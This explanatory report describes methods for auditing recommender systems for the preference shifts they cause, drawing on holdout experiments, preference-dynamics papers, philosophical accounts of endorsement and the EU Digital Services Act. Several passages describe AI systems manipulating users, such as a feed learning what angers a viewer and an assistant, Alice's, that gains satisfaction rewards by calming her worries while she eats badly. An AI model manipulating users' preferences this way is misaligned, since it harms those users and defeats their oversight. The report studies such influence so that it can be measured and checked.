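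We would expect this if anger makes people click on posts they would rather not see. It could also mean people give respectable answers in surveys and follow their real tastes elsewhere. People give up nothing by answering, and their answers usually don't affect their feeds. This removes some of the influences in the formula, but also a reason to think carefully.

Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if the ranking followed users' stated preferences. Users would see less angry and partisan content, but might see more posts that agreed with their existing views. An auditor should therefore report both measures and try to explain any gap between them. The comparison shows how well a ranking serves people's preferences at one time, but gives little evidence of whether the ranking has changed those preferences.

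### A worked case: fitness videos

Suppose a company randomly assigns 20,000 new users to two equal groups, one with an adaptive video feed and a holdout whose feed does not adapt. In the first week, everyone gets the same menu, and 20% of the videos they choose are about fitness. By the eighth week, the figure in the adaptive group is 50%. This rise alone does not show that the feed has made people more interested in fitness, because the feed may also have changed which videos they could choose from.

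The auditor uses the first week's menu as a neutral menu and shows it to both groups again. The adaptive group now chooses fitness 30% of the time and the holdout 26%. She can divide the rise of 30 percentage points into three parts:

50 − 20 = (50 − 30) + (26 − 20) + (30 − 26) = 20 + 6 + 4

Twenty points come from the menu, because the same people choose much less fitness when they see the old menu. Six points come from change that would have happened anyway, perhaps because summer was approaching. Only 4 points come from a shift in preference that the system caused. The system also caused the 20 points by filling the menu with fitness videos, but that changed what people could choose, not what they wanted.

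The 20-point figure is correct only if the two measurements in the eighth week differ only in the menu. If people took the test at lunchtime and watched their normal feed at night, the time of day could explain part of the gap. The test menu must also be equally new to everyone. People who watched the same videos two months earlier may avoid them out of boredom, so the auditor should replace each video with an unfamiliar one of the same kind.

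To interpret the 6 points, she has to assume that the holdout shows how the adaptive group would have developed without adaptation. Spillovers between the groups or uneven dropout would undermine that assumption. The 4 points apply only to the comparison with a non-adaptive feed. Without a holdout, she could estimate the 26% only with a model of how preferences change.

The result also depends on the test menu. Suppose that on a typical menu from the eighth week, the adaptive group chooses fitness 50% of the time and the holdout 44%. The system's effect is then 6 points instead of 4. Both figures are correct, since a change in taste can matter more when there are more fitness videos to choose from, but the auditor has to say which menu she used.

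The 4-point difference is also subject to chance. If each person makes one choice from the neutral menu, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.2 points. With only 1,000 people in each group, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, and the audit would show that there was probably an effect but little about its size.

Finally, she has to assume that the two groups choose from the neutral menu under the same constraints. The menu is the same, but eight weeks of different feeds may have changed what people notice or whom they follow. For each possibility, she can alter the test for a random part of both groups and see whether the 4-point gap shrinks:

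| Possible explanation of the gap | Change to the test |
|---|---|
| The adaptive group has learned to spot fitness videos quickly | People must look at every title before they choose |
| Fitness videos have become easier to follow for people who know the exercises | All videos explain the basics and have the same length |
| People find fitness videos hard to resist in the moment | They choose today what they will watch tomorrow |
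| Their new friends on the platform talk about fitness | They choose among videos that none of their friends will see |

Strategic clicks need a separate test because the holdout does not control for them. People whose feed adapts have a reason to click on fitness videos to get more of them, but people in the holdout do not if they have noticed that their feed never reacts. A difference between the groups could therefore come entirely from users steering their feeds.

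The auditor can adapt the design of Cen and colleagues. She tells a random half of each group that their choices from the test menu will affect their feed, and tells the other half that their choices won't. Where the feed can adapt, she makes sure that both statements are true. For the holdout, she can promise to switch on adaptation after the test. Some people won't believe her, so she should also ask participants what they expected to happen.

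Suppose the holdout chooses fitness 26% of the time in both halves, while the adaptive group chooses it 30% of the time when the clicks count and 27% when they do not. About 3 points of the 4-point gap between the groups would then come from attempts to steer the feed. With 5,000 people in each half, the confidence interval for the remaining 1-point gap would run from about −0.7 to 2.7 points, so the auditor could no longer claim that the feed had changed people's taste for fitness.

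## Estimating the preference shifts a system causes

In the fitness example, the auditor used a holdout to see how tastes would have developed without an adaptive feed. If the company keeps no holdout, or has not yet released the policy, the auditor has to work from records of earlier use and a model of how preferences change.

### Learning from past menus and choices

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning such a model from the menus people saw and what they chose, both of which a company already logs. The method has four steps.

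1. **Describe the user.** A list of numbers, *u*ₜ, stands for a user's preferences at time *t*, and another list, *x*, describes each item. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value of the item to her. Her preferences belong to a wider internal state, which also includes, for example, what she expects the feed to show next. Nobody can observe this state, and it may change after every menu.
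2. **Assume a choice model.** This is a rule that links preferences to choices. In the tests, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to *e*^(*β* × value) and to the item's share of the menu. Suppose a baking video is worth 0.9 to a user and a comedy video 0.2. With *β* = 1, she chooses baking about twice as often as comedy, and with *β* = 4, about 16 times as often.
3. **Train a network.** The network reads a user's past menus and choices and estimates what her preferences will be at the next step. The choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of what she will choose from the next menu. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices in the log, so nobody has to tell it what anyone's preferences were.
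4. **Simulate the future.** Starting from a real user's history, the network estimates her preferences, the new policy picks a menu, and the computer draws a choice. It adds both to the history and repeats the process. The average over many such runs is the forecast.

A forecast that starts today misses any influence the feed has already had. If several hundred videos have given a woman a taste for baking, the simulation starts with that taste. Carroll and colleagues therefore also train a network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and then simulate how those preferences would have developed under another policy from the beginning.

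Both versions can fail if a new policy leads to histories unlike any in the log. The researchers hope that real logs, which usually come from many policies, will reduce this problem.

### The distance from a safe shift

To judge a forecast, the auditor needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that the auditor trusts not to be particularly harmful. They measure how far a policy *π* departs from them with:

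*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(*π*) − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(safe)]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user chooses under the policy. The first term is its value to her given the preferences she has developed under the policy, and the second is its value given the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. E is the average over possible outcomes.

Suppose a user chooses baking videos at three points in time, and the policy has raised her liking for them to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If her liking would otherwise have stayed at 0.5, the distance is:

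(0.6 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8

If it would have risen anyway, through 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the distance is:

(0.6 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.6) + (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5

An auditor who investigates every distance above 0.6 would investigate the policy in the first case and clear it in the second, even though the user behaves the same way in both.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first, which they call very crude, is the user's initial preferences. The second is the "natural preference shift", which is ideally how a user's preferences would develop if she could access and take in all the content. Since nobody can observe such a user, they substitute one who is shown random menus of content.

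*D* can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the user's liking for baking would have risen through 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 without the policy, *D* is −0.1. A rise in one person's liking can also cancel out a fall in another's when the auditor averages over users. She can avoid this by adding up the absolute differences. But *D* would still cover only the items people choose, so it would miss a user's lost interest in comedy if that user no longer picks any. The researchers note that other measures could easily replace theirs.

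### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, because checking the estimates required knowing the true preferences. The simulated users shifted their preferences towards what they expected the feed to offer. These preferences were represented as points on a circle and started near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a feed could get more engagement from them, especially at 270.

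The researchers trained a long-horizon and a short-horizon policy to maximise engagement. They also trained a "penalised" version of each, whose objective gave equal weight to engagement, the value of the chosen items under users' initial preferences, and the value of those items under the preferences users would have had with a random feed. The last two columns of the table show *D*, calculated from the published averages.

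| Policy | Engagement | Value under first preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | *D* from first preferences | *D* from random feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

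The long-horizon policy earned the most engagement by shifting users' preferences towards 270 degrees. On average, the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The short-horizon policy shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. With a random feed, preferences drifted the other way, towards 80 degrees.

The penalty almost eliminated the shift from the random-feed baseline. It also reduced the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-horizon policy. The paper describes this reduction as slight, but it would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

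These figures assume that the auditor knows exactly how users' preferences change, but in practice she would have to rely on the trained network. The researchers had trained four long-horizon policies, with and without a penalty, on either the true users or the network's simulations. The network's estimates still ranked both penalised policies above both unpenalised ones, but greatly underestimated the worst shift. For the unpenalised long-horizon policy in the table, the estimated distance from the random-feed baseline was 3.53, while the true distance was 8.58. For the penalised one, the estimate was 1.54 and the true distance 0.71. An auditor could use such estimates to choose between two policies, but not to report how much either one shifts users' preferences.

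Even this test favoured the method. About 40% of the menus in the training data were the same evenly mixed menu that the random feed shows. This gave the network plenty of evidence about its baseline, but few companies would show their users that many unselected menus.

### When the choice model is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour reveals preferences only under further assumptions, which the choice model supplies here. Suppose a user picks a baking video 16 times as often as a comedy video. With *β* = 4, she values the baking video 0.7 points more. An auditor who wrongly assumes that *β* = 1 would estimate the difference at 2.8 points. If the user merely starts choosing more consistently over time, the auditor could mistake this for a growing taste for baking.

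Carroll and colleagues tested this by giving the network wrong values of *β*. With a moderate error, it estimated preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change. Larger errors worsened both its estimates of preferences and its predictions of choices. An auditor may be able to detect these larger errors by checking the predicted choices against real data.

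However, the test varied only how consistently users choose. It did not include users who overlook half the menu or click to steer the feed. A network could learn to predict such clicks well and still infer the wrong preferences from them.

A company could test part of the method on real users. It would train the network on logs from before an A/B test, predict what each group would later choose from a neutral menu, and compare the predictions with the actual choices. None of the later studies discussed below tests the method on real users.

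### Removing the system's influence from a log

Other researchers have tried to work out what users would have chosen or rated if the system had not influenced the data. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start with a single table of users' ratings and treat it as a sum:

observed ratings = true ratings + ratings due to the recommender

They acknowledge that nobody can separate the two parts without strong assumptions. In their model, the recommender predicts a user's missing ratings from her ratings of similar items. She accepts some of these recommendations, and the resulting ratings affect the next round of predictions. If this feedback is not too strong, the combined effect of the rounds is given by a formula that can be reversed.

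The method breaks the table down into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like several action films. Each pattern has a strength, *σ*, and the formula for its strength without the recommender is:

*σ*(true) = −1 / (2*ασ*(observed)) + √(1 / (4*α*²*σ*(observed)²) + 1/*α*)

The number *α* represents how strongly recommendations feed back into the ratings. With *α* = 1, the correction reduces an observed strength of 2 to 0.78, but a strength of 0.5 only to 0.41. It reduces strong patterns most because feedback has amplified them most.

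The researchers applied this to real data and calculated the share of ratings that showed signs of influence. The share was 4% to 5% for Jester, a set of ratings of jokes collected without a recommender; 27% for Netflix; and 28% to 38% for three versions of MovieLens, a film-rating dataset. In MusicLab, an online music experiment, it was 11% when people could not see how often others had downloaded a song and 15% when they could.

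These figures reflect more than the recommender's influence, although their order is plausible. MusicLab had no recommender of the kind the model describes, yet 11% of its ratings were flagged even without download counts. Wine ratings also scored higher than fine-food ratings (16% versus 12%). Sinha and colleagues found such results for alcohol surprising and suggested that reviewers may respond to shared features such as a wine's age.

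*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes a way to correct the data while the system is learning. In one example, one user likes drama and horror films and another likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend drama to both, they rate it highly, and the system keeps recommending drama without discovering how their tastes differ. The correction weights each rating in training using the probability that the system would recommend the film given the data so far. The company can calculate this probability, but an outsider usually cannot. In simulations, the correction improved recommendations more than earlier methods did.

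Both methods assume that users' true preferences stay the same. If a feed has given a woman a real taste for baking, Sinha and colleagues must attribute her high ratings either to her true preference or to the recommender's influence, although they reflect both. Such methods can help an auditor find out how much the menu distorted a log, but they cannot estimate a preference shift.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses data from Netflix and allows past choices to affect later ones. It addresses Heckman's problem of separating this effect from lasting differences between people, and simulates what users would choose from other catalogues. Its basic model learns each title's characteristics from people's choices, so it cannot make predictions for titles that Netflix does not yet offer. An extended version can, by using descriptions from human labellers. But the study is about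 how recommendations affect what people watch, so it does not show whether the method Carroll and colleagues propose can recover real users' preferences.

### Writing the rules of change by hand

An auditor without enough data to train a network can write down a rule for how preferences change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that such rules should come from experiments in psychology. They turn three known effects into formulas:

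- **Mere exposure:** people come to like what they see often. Each recommendation moves a user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards the item.
- **Operant conditioning:** people return to what rewards them. An item that is better than the user expected moves her preferences towards it, and a disappointing one moves them away.
- **Hedonic adaptation:** people get used to things. Preferences return to a personal baseline, whatever the feed shows.

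Suppose a user's taste for baking is 0.4, a baking video has the value 1, and each step moves her taste a tenth of the way toward its target. With mere exposure, one video raises her taste to 0.46, and ten raise it to 0.79. With hedonic adaptation and a personal baseline of 0.3, ten steps lower it to about 0.33. With operant conditioning, a pleasant surprise of size 0.5 raises her taste to 0.43, but an equally large disappointment lowers it to 0.33.

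Psychology experiments have not settled which rule to use. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each additional exposure to pictures of invented products raised people's ratings of the products' proportions by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. In others, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 within a minute, and enjoyment of a painting fell by 12 points over three short viewings.

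The rules also lead to different predictions. In simulations of a feed that always shows the item predicted to appeal most to the user, mere exposure led the user to settle on a single item. Under operant conditioning, her enthusiasm for an item grew until the feed could no longer exceed her expectations, then collapsed, and later returned for something else. An auditor could look for such cycles in real logs. Curmei and colleagues did not, and they do not claim that their models would fit real data well.

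They also criticise the simulated users of Carroll and colleagues. Those users choose whichever preferences will be more convenient, an idea taken from economics. The paper does not discuss whether people do this when they use a recommendation feed. The network learns from the data, so it does not depend on this rule, but the evidence that it works depends on the rule.

Another of their simulations shows that common measures of a healthy feed can mislead. They designed a policy that recommends only items in the direction the user's tastes are already moving. With mere exposure, this policy pushed the user from one interest to the next. Engagement and the diversity of what she watched were both higher than with the standard policy, so a company that monitored only those two measures would have considered it an improvement.

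Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyze a mathematical model in which preferences shift as in mere exposure, except that each recommendation has less effect than the one before. Their recommender is designed as if preferences never change. Its estimate of the user's preferences still becomes accurate in the long run, because the estimate and the preferences converge to the same point. A feed's accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that it hasn't changed its users' preferences.

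Where users' preferences settle depends on how much the system explores. If it nearly always recommends what it currently rates highest, users can end up preferring one narrow kind of item, and which kind depends on what they liked at first. If it makes more random recommendations, preferences can only settle at one point, whatever users liked at first.

Users may also resist these shifts. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who click less to control how far their opinions drift. In its simulations, people who did not adjust their clicking ended up with opinions distributed much like the recommendations, while people who steadily cut back kept their original opinions. If real people behave this way, those who resist leave fewer records in the log, so a network trained on it would learn mostly about people who are easier to influence.

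### Is a random feed natural?

Lankireddy and colleagues also show a problem with using a random feed as the baseline. In their model, random recommendations pull every user towards the average of the catalogue. If 30 of every 100 videos are about baking, a person who loves baking and a person who dislikes it both end up with a taste for baking of 0.3. Curmei and colleagues found a similar effect with mere exposure. A "natural" shift of this kind depends on the company's catalogue, so the company could change the shift by adding more baking videos.

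Users also tend to follow recommendations closely even when these are random, according to evidence cited in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025). Without a personalised feed, few people would watch randomly chosen videos instead. Most would search, follow links from friends or do something else, any of which could change their tastes in other ways.

Carroll and colleagues describe the random feed as an approximation. They reply to this kind of objection that a large distance from a safe shift marks a policy for investigation but does not prove it harmful. They accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will sometimes penalise harmless policies.

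This is a good answer to the worry about false alarms, but it does not address false reassurance. Suppose a third of a platform's videos promote betting. A random feed might then increase people's interest in betting. A personalised feed that increased it equally would have a distance of about zero, so nobody would investigate it.

An auditor can reduce this risk by measuring a policy's distance from several baselines, such as first preferences, a random feed and a chronological feed, and investigating any policy that is far from at least one of them. She should also check how the random feed affects people before she treats it as safe. In the betting example, the comparison with first preferences would reveal the shift. It would also flag a user who had taken up running and was glad of it, because none of these distances accounts for the user's meta-preferences.

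## Deciding whether the user endorses a change

Suppose that in January, Daniel watches videos about cooking and football and avoids politics. In March, his feed shows him a few videos about rising rents. He watches them to the end, and more follow. By June, he spends an hour a day on political videos, has joined a campaign for rent control and says he is glad. Suppose also that the auditor somehow knows none of this would have happened without the feed.

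This does not show that the feed wronged him, since people may welcome a taste they got from a system and regret one they got elsewhere. The auditor needs another standard, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several.

### What Daniel wants to want

Ashton and Franklin would start with Daniel's meta-preferences. They distinguish four combinations, shown here for politics:

| | He enjoys political videos | He dislikes political videos |
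|---|---|---|
| He likes this about himself | "Righteous pleasure": he is glad to follow politics | "Righteous hatred": he is glad to stay out of it |
| He dislikes this about himself | "Guilty pleasure": he wishes he didn't enjoy them | "Guilty hatred": they bore him, and he is ashamed of that |

If Daniel was ashamed in January that politics bored him, the feed gave him an interest he had wanted. A feed designed never to change him would have kept him in a state he wanted to leave, which Ashton and Franklin also consider a bad outcome. If he was happy to stay out of politics, the same videos changed him against his wishes.

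Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are a steadier standard than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. However, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Someone who vaguely feels they ought to follow the news may reasonably go on watching football. Asking what the user would want after calm reflection doesn't solve the problem either. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, so trusting calm reflection more is itself a meta-preference.

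People also care about how their preferences change. Daniel might be happy to let an argument persuade him but object to a feed that had learned to keep him watching by making him angry. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a system should ask for consent before it shows something likely to change what the user wants, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. But Daniel's interest grew out of several hundred short videos, none of which would have seemed to need a warning. They also suggest that the system could tell users the preferences it has inferred, which is easier to do. Daniel could then have said in April whether he was interested in rent control.

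### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person unconsciously comes to want what is available, as opposed to deliberately shaping their own character. As political videos filled Daniel's feed, football became harder to find. If he now thinks football is childish, this may be sour grapes. The auditor could make football videos easy to find again and see whether he still thinks so.

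Franklin and colleagues summarise a related argument by the philosopher Ben Colburn. A person who is unaware of an influence can't correctly understand why he has the preference it produced, and this interferes with his autonomy. Daniel may believe that he follows politics because rents went up, when he actually follows it because the feed kept showing him videos that made him angry. On this view, his interest is suspect even if he likes having it. The test is demanding, since few people could correctly explain their taste in music.

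Martha Nussbaum is more concerned with deprivation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she discusses women in India who had come to accept unequal pay or a husband's violence as part of a woman's life. She argues that their acceptance did not make these conditions just, and she judges the conditions by a list of things everyone should be able to do, including taking part in politics. By this standard, Daniel's January preference may be the suspect one. If he avoided politics because he had grown up believing that people like him had no say, the feed may have helped him, and an auditor who used his January preferences as the baseline would wrongly record the change as harm.

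Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), objects to treating people who have adapted to deprivation as if they could not think for themselves, since many choose sensibly among bad options. Khader accepts that outsiders may question preferences that conflict with a person's basic well-being, but says they should do so in discussion with that person. Perhaps Daniel avoided politics because he had two jobs and a landlord who evicted people for complaining. The auditor should ask him what he would have had to give up or risk to be politically active in January, and what he gives up or risks now. She should not dismiss his answers just because he formed his views in difficult circumstances.

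### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a first child doesn't know what it will be like, and may value different things after becoming a parent.

Most new interests change a person less than this, but joining a political movement can have a similar effect. If Daniel had said in January that he did not want to become political, he would have been rejecting a life he could not yet imagine. The auditor should still record his answer, since it was his to give, but it would be weak evidence of whether that life would suit him.

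Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes giving weight to what a person values at different times. Suppose that, compared with his old life, Daniel rates a politically active life at −4 in January and at 6 in June. With equal weights, the total is positive:

0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = 1

If his January view counts for more, it is negative:

0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = −1

The verdict depends on the weights, which cannot be measured. The sum also assumes that both ratings use the same scale. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that treating a person as a series of selves ignores the practical unity that makes them one person.

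### Whether the feed manipulated him

Many people would object to Daniel's new interest only if the feed had manipulated him. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Auditing the objective can reveal the incentives, but the other three are harder to establish.

**Intent.** They say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This does not require a human-like mind. An auditor could block one of the ways the feed influences Daniel and see whether it finds another. If it does, that suggests planning. A feed that came across the rent videos by chance did not intend anything. However, there is no agreed way to measure intent, and the effect on Daniel could be the same with or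 without it.

**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence is persuaded if he agrees to it and coerced if he doesn't, so manipulation probably requires some ignorance, but they can't say how much. Daniel, for example, knows that an algorithm picks his videos, but not that it has learned what makes him angry. Ashton and Franklin disagree that ignorance is required and hold that people can be manipulated even when they understand how the manipulation works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes the middle position that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes backfires.

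On one definition, an action harms a person if he would have been better off overall without it. The auditor has to decide what Daniel's life would have been like without the feed and whether it would have been better. If he has moved to the left politically, people's answers to the second question will probably depend on their own politics. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would also make a tutoring program manipulative if it picks maths exercises to improve pupils' beliefs about maths.

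Daniel could be glad that he is interested in politics and still resent how he became interested. The auditor should therefore ask him about each separately.

### Eight ways to serve someone who changes

A company that wants to serve Daniel well has to decide which of his preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, compare eight answers. Suppose that Daniel would rate an evening on the feed as follows:

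| | Political videos | Usual videos |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel without the interest | −2 | 3 |
| Daniel with the interest | 5 | 1 |

An evening of political videos gives him the interest or maintains it, and an evening of his usual videos ends it. He starts without the interest. The feed plans ten evenings ahead, and showing his usual videos counts as doing nothing.

With **real-time preferences**, each evening is scored by Daniel's view that evening. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the later gains outweigh the early loss. Politics scores −2 + 9 × 5 = 43 points, compared with 10 × 3 = 30 for the usual videos.

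With **final preferences**, his view at the end counts for all ten evenings. Politics earns 10 × 5 = 50 points and the usual videos 30. Influence wins even over a single evening, by 5 points to 3, because his initial dislike doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training assistants on human ratings, because raters judge an answer only after they have read it.

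Under **initial preferences**, every outcome is scored by the preferences the user had when he joined. Politics earns −20 and the usual videos earn 30, so the feed does not steer him toward politics. But if he had already been interested in politics when he joined, politics would earn 50 and the usual videos 10, resulting in reward lock-in.

The fourth answer allows only **unambiguously desirable influence**. Every set of preferences that Daniel could come to have must rate the feed's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the feed must choose one for which no alternative rates higher under one set of preferences without rating lower under another. Daniel without the interest rejects the political videos, so the feed does nothing, although Daniel with the interest would rate ten usual evenings at only 10 points instead of 50. Suppose there is also a series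 on tenants' rights, which he would rate at 4 without the interest and 6 with it. Both ratings are higher than those for the usual videos, so the feed may show the series even if it makes him political. But such options may be rare. In several of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

The remaining four have similar problems:

| Objective | What counts | Choice for Daniel | Weakness |
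|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The preferences he would have had without the system | Usual videos | Cannot help him improve on that course, and can still push some people into lives they dislike |
| Constrained real-time | His view each evening, but the system must not alter how his preferences develop | Usual videos | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | His current view of this evening | Usual videos, or politics once he has the interest | Still rewards influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
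| Privileged | Preferences that somebody has picked as the right ones | Depends on who picks | Somebody has to pick |

Daniel's ratings are invented, as are the small examples Carroll and colleagues use. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The model Carroll and colleagues use also cannot directly express a meta-preference. It can record that Daniel dislikes political videos, but not that he would like to become someone who enjoys them. Carroll and colleagues still see some reason for hope, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having solved the problem in theory.

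### Judging the system by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences change and conflict. If Daniel had only learned some facts about rents, an assistant could try to serve the preferences he would have if he were well informed. But if his values have changed, his new preferences may be no better informed than his old ones, and more information can't show which ones the assistant should serve.

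They propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its role. They argue that developers already do something like this, since the people who rate an assistant's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that these judgements stay fixed after the company collects them, while users and the world keep changing.

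According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant does not claim to know for certain what a person wants. It helps him make hard choices but does not make them for him. It puts his values ahead of his immediate requests when the two conflict. It lets those values grow through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them, and it takes other people's interests into account.

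In Daniel's case, this moves the question from his state of mind to the feed's conduct, which is easier to audit. The auditor could check whether the feed also offered him good arguments against rent control, and whether it showed him less politics when he asked it to. But a standard that forbids manipulation has to define it. A feed's role is also less clear than an assistant's. Entertainers are allowed to play on people's emotions in ways that librarians are not, and a company will prefer whichever role suits its business. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone affected should negotiate these standards, but for feeds that negotiation has hardly begun.

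### Asking four times

An auditor who wants to know whether users endorse a change has to ask them, more than once. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people in advance, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them again whether they approve of a change once it has happened. An audit could extend this to four interviews:

1. **Before.** When people join, the auditor asks which interests they would like to gain or lose, and which kinds of influence they would accept. She asks about a dozen topics, so that the question does not itself draw attention to politics.
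2. **After.** Some months later, she uses a neutral menu and a holdout to establish that preferences have shifted. She then asks people whether they are glad of their present interests, in the same words for both groups.
3. **After time away.** A random half of the users with the adaptive feed spend a month without it, and the rest keep using it. She asks everyone again.
4. **After disclosure.** She tells a random half of each group what the feed did, for example that it showed people like Daniel eight times as many political videos as a feed that did not adapt. The others read a text of the same length about something else. She then repeats the questions.

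The comparison text in the last step matters because people asked about influence can be led to the answer the question suggests. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. The auditor can reduce it by asking half of the people whether they are glad of the change and half whether they regret it. The disclosure must also be accurate. An experiment measures the feed's average effect, so she can't tell Daniel how it affected him in particular.

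Suppose 70% of the 200 people who read the other text approve of their new interest in politics, compared with 55% of the 200 who read the disclosure. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 24. Some people therefore seem to have approved only because they didn't know an algorithm had influenced them, although a few may simply have disliked being told. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. It tests whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter the effect, by measuring how far people's beliefs move during a conversation.

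The auditor then compares each person's answers:

| Before | After | After time away | After disclosure | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the interest | Glad | Glad | Glad | He endorses it |
| Wanted the interest | Glad | Glad | Objects to the method | He endorses the interest but not the influence |
| No view | Glad | Not glad | Not glad | His approval depended on using the feed |
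| Did not want it | Not glad | Not glad | Not glad | The change is unwelcome |
| Did not want it | Glad | Glad | Glad | He learned something, or his standard changed |

The auditor should try to reach people who left before the second interview, since some may have left because they hated how the feed changed them. She should also run the survey herself, because a company that earns money when users watch an hour of political videos a day has a reason to word the questions in its own favour. Even a user's honest endorsement doesn't always settle whether the company may make the change, because some people may want to become more hateful.

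### When the standard has changed too

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and the assistant has learned that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. If an auditor asked her at that point, she would approve of the influence, although it would have horrified her at the start.

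Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system required to respect meta-preferences, as they propose, could try to change those first and then change the user's other preferences with the user's approval. They do not know how easy this would be.

Time away may not restore Daniel's old standard, because he would still have his friends from the campaign, just as people on X kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Disclosure may not help either, because he would judge what he learned by his new values. Asking whether he endorses those values raises the same problem, since he would also use them to answer that question.

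The auditor can at least find out whether the standard has changed by asking people in the first interview what makes a good life, and asking again later. Suppose that in January, 30% of both groups consider political activity part of a good life, and that by June the figure is 50% with the adaptive feed and 32% in the holdout. The feed has probably changed the standard of many people, so their approval in June is not independent evidence in its favour. But this does not show that they were right in January, and people like Daniel may have good reasons for their new view.

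In such cases, the auditor should report both verdicts with their dates instead of averaging them. If she needs a single rule, she could count a change as endorsed only when the person's earlier and later standards both approve of it. Alice's new eating habits would fail this test, as they should. Daniel's interest in politics would also fail if he had been content to avoid politics in January, even if he never regretted the change.

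## Legal duties, auditors' access and systems that keep changing

Auditors usually need the company's cooperation to maintain a holdout for months or interview thousands of users repeatedly. In most of the world, a company can refuse. The main exception is the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year.

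### Who may see what

| Who | What they can demand | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Users | An explanation of what mainly determines their recommendations, and an option that does not use profiling | 27, 38 |
| The yearly auditor | The data, premises and answers needed for the audit | 37 |
| Vetted researchers | Internal data for research on systemic risks in the EU | 40 |
| The European Commission and national regulators | Data for checking compliance, and explanations of how the algorithms work and how the company tests them | 40 |

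Article 27, which also applies to smaller platforms, requires a platform to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender in plain language, including the most significant criteria and why some count for more than others. If the platform offers several versions of the feed, it must let users switch between them easily from the place where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, such as a list of the day's most watched videos.

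Article 34 comes closest to requiring platforms to examine how a feed affects its users. Each year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, a large platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections, minors and mental well-being. It must also consider how its recommender contributes to them. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds. The platform does the assessment itself, and the yearly auditor checks whether it did so properly.

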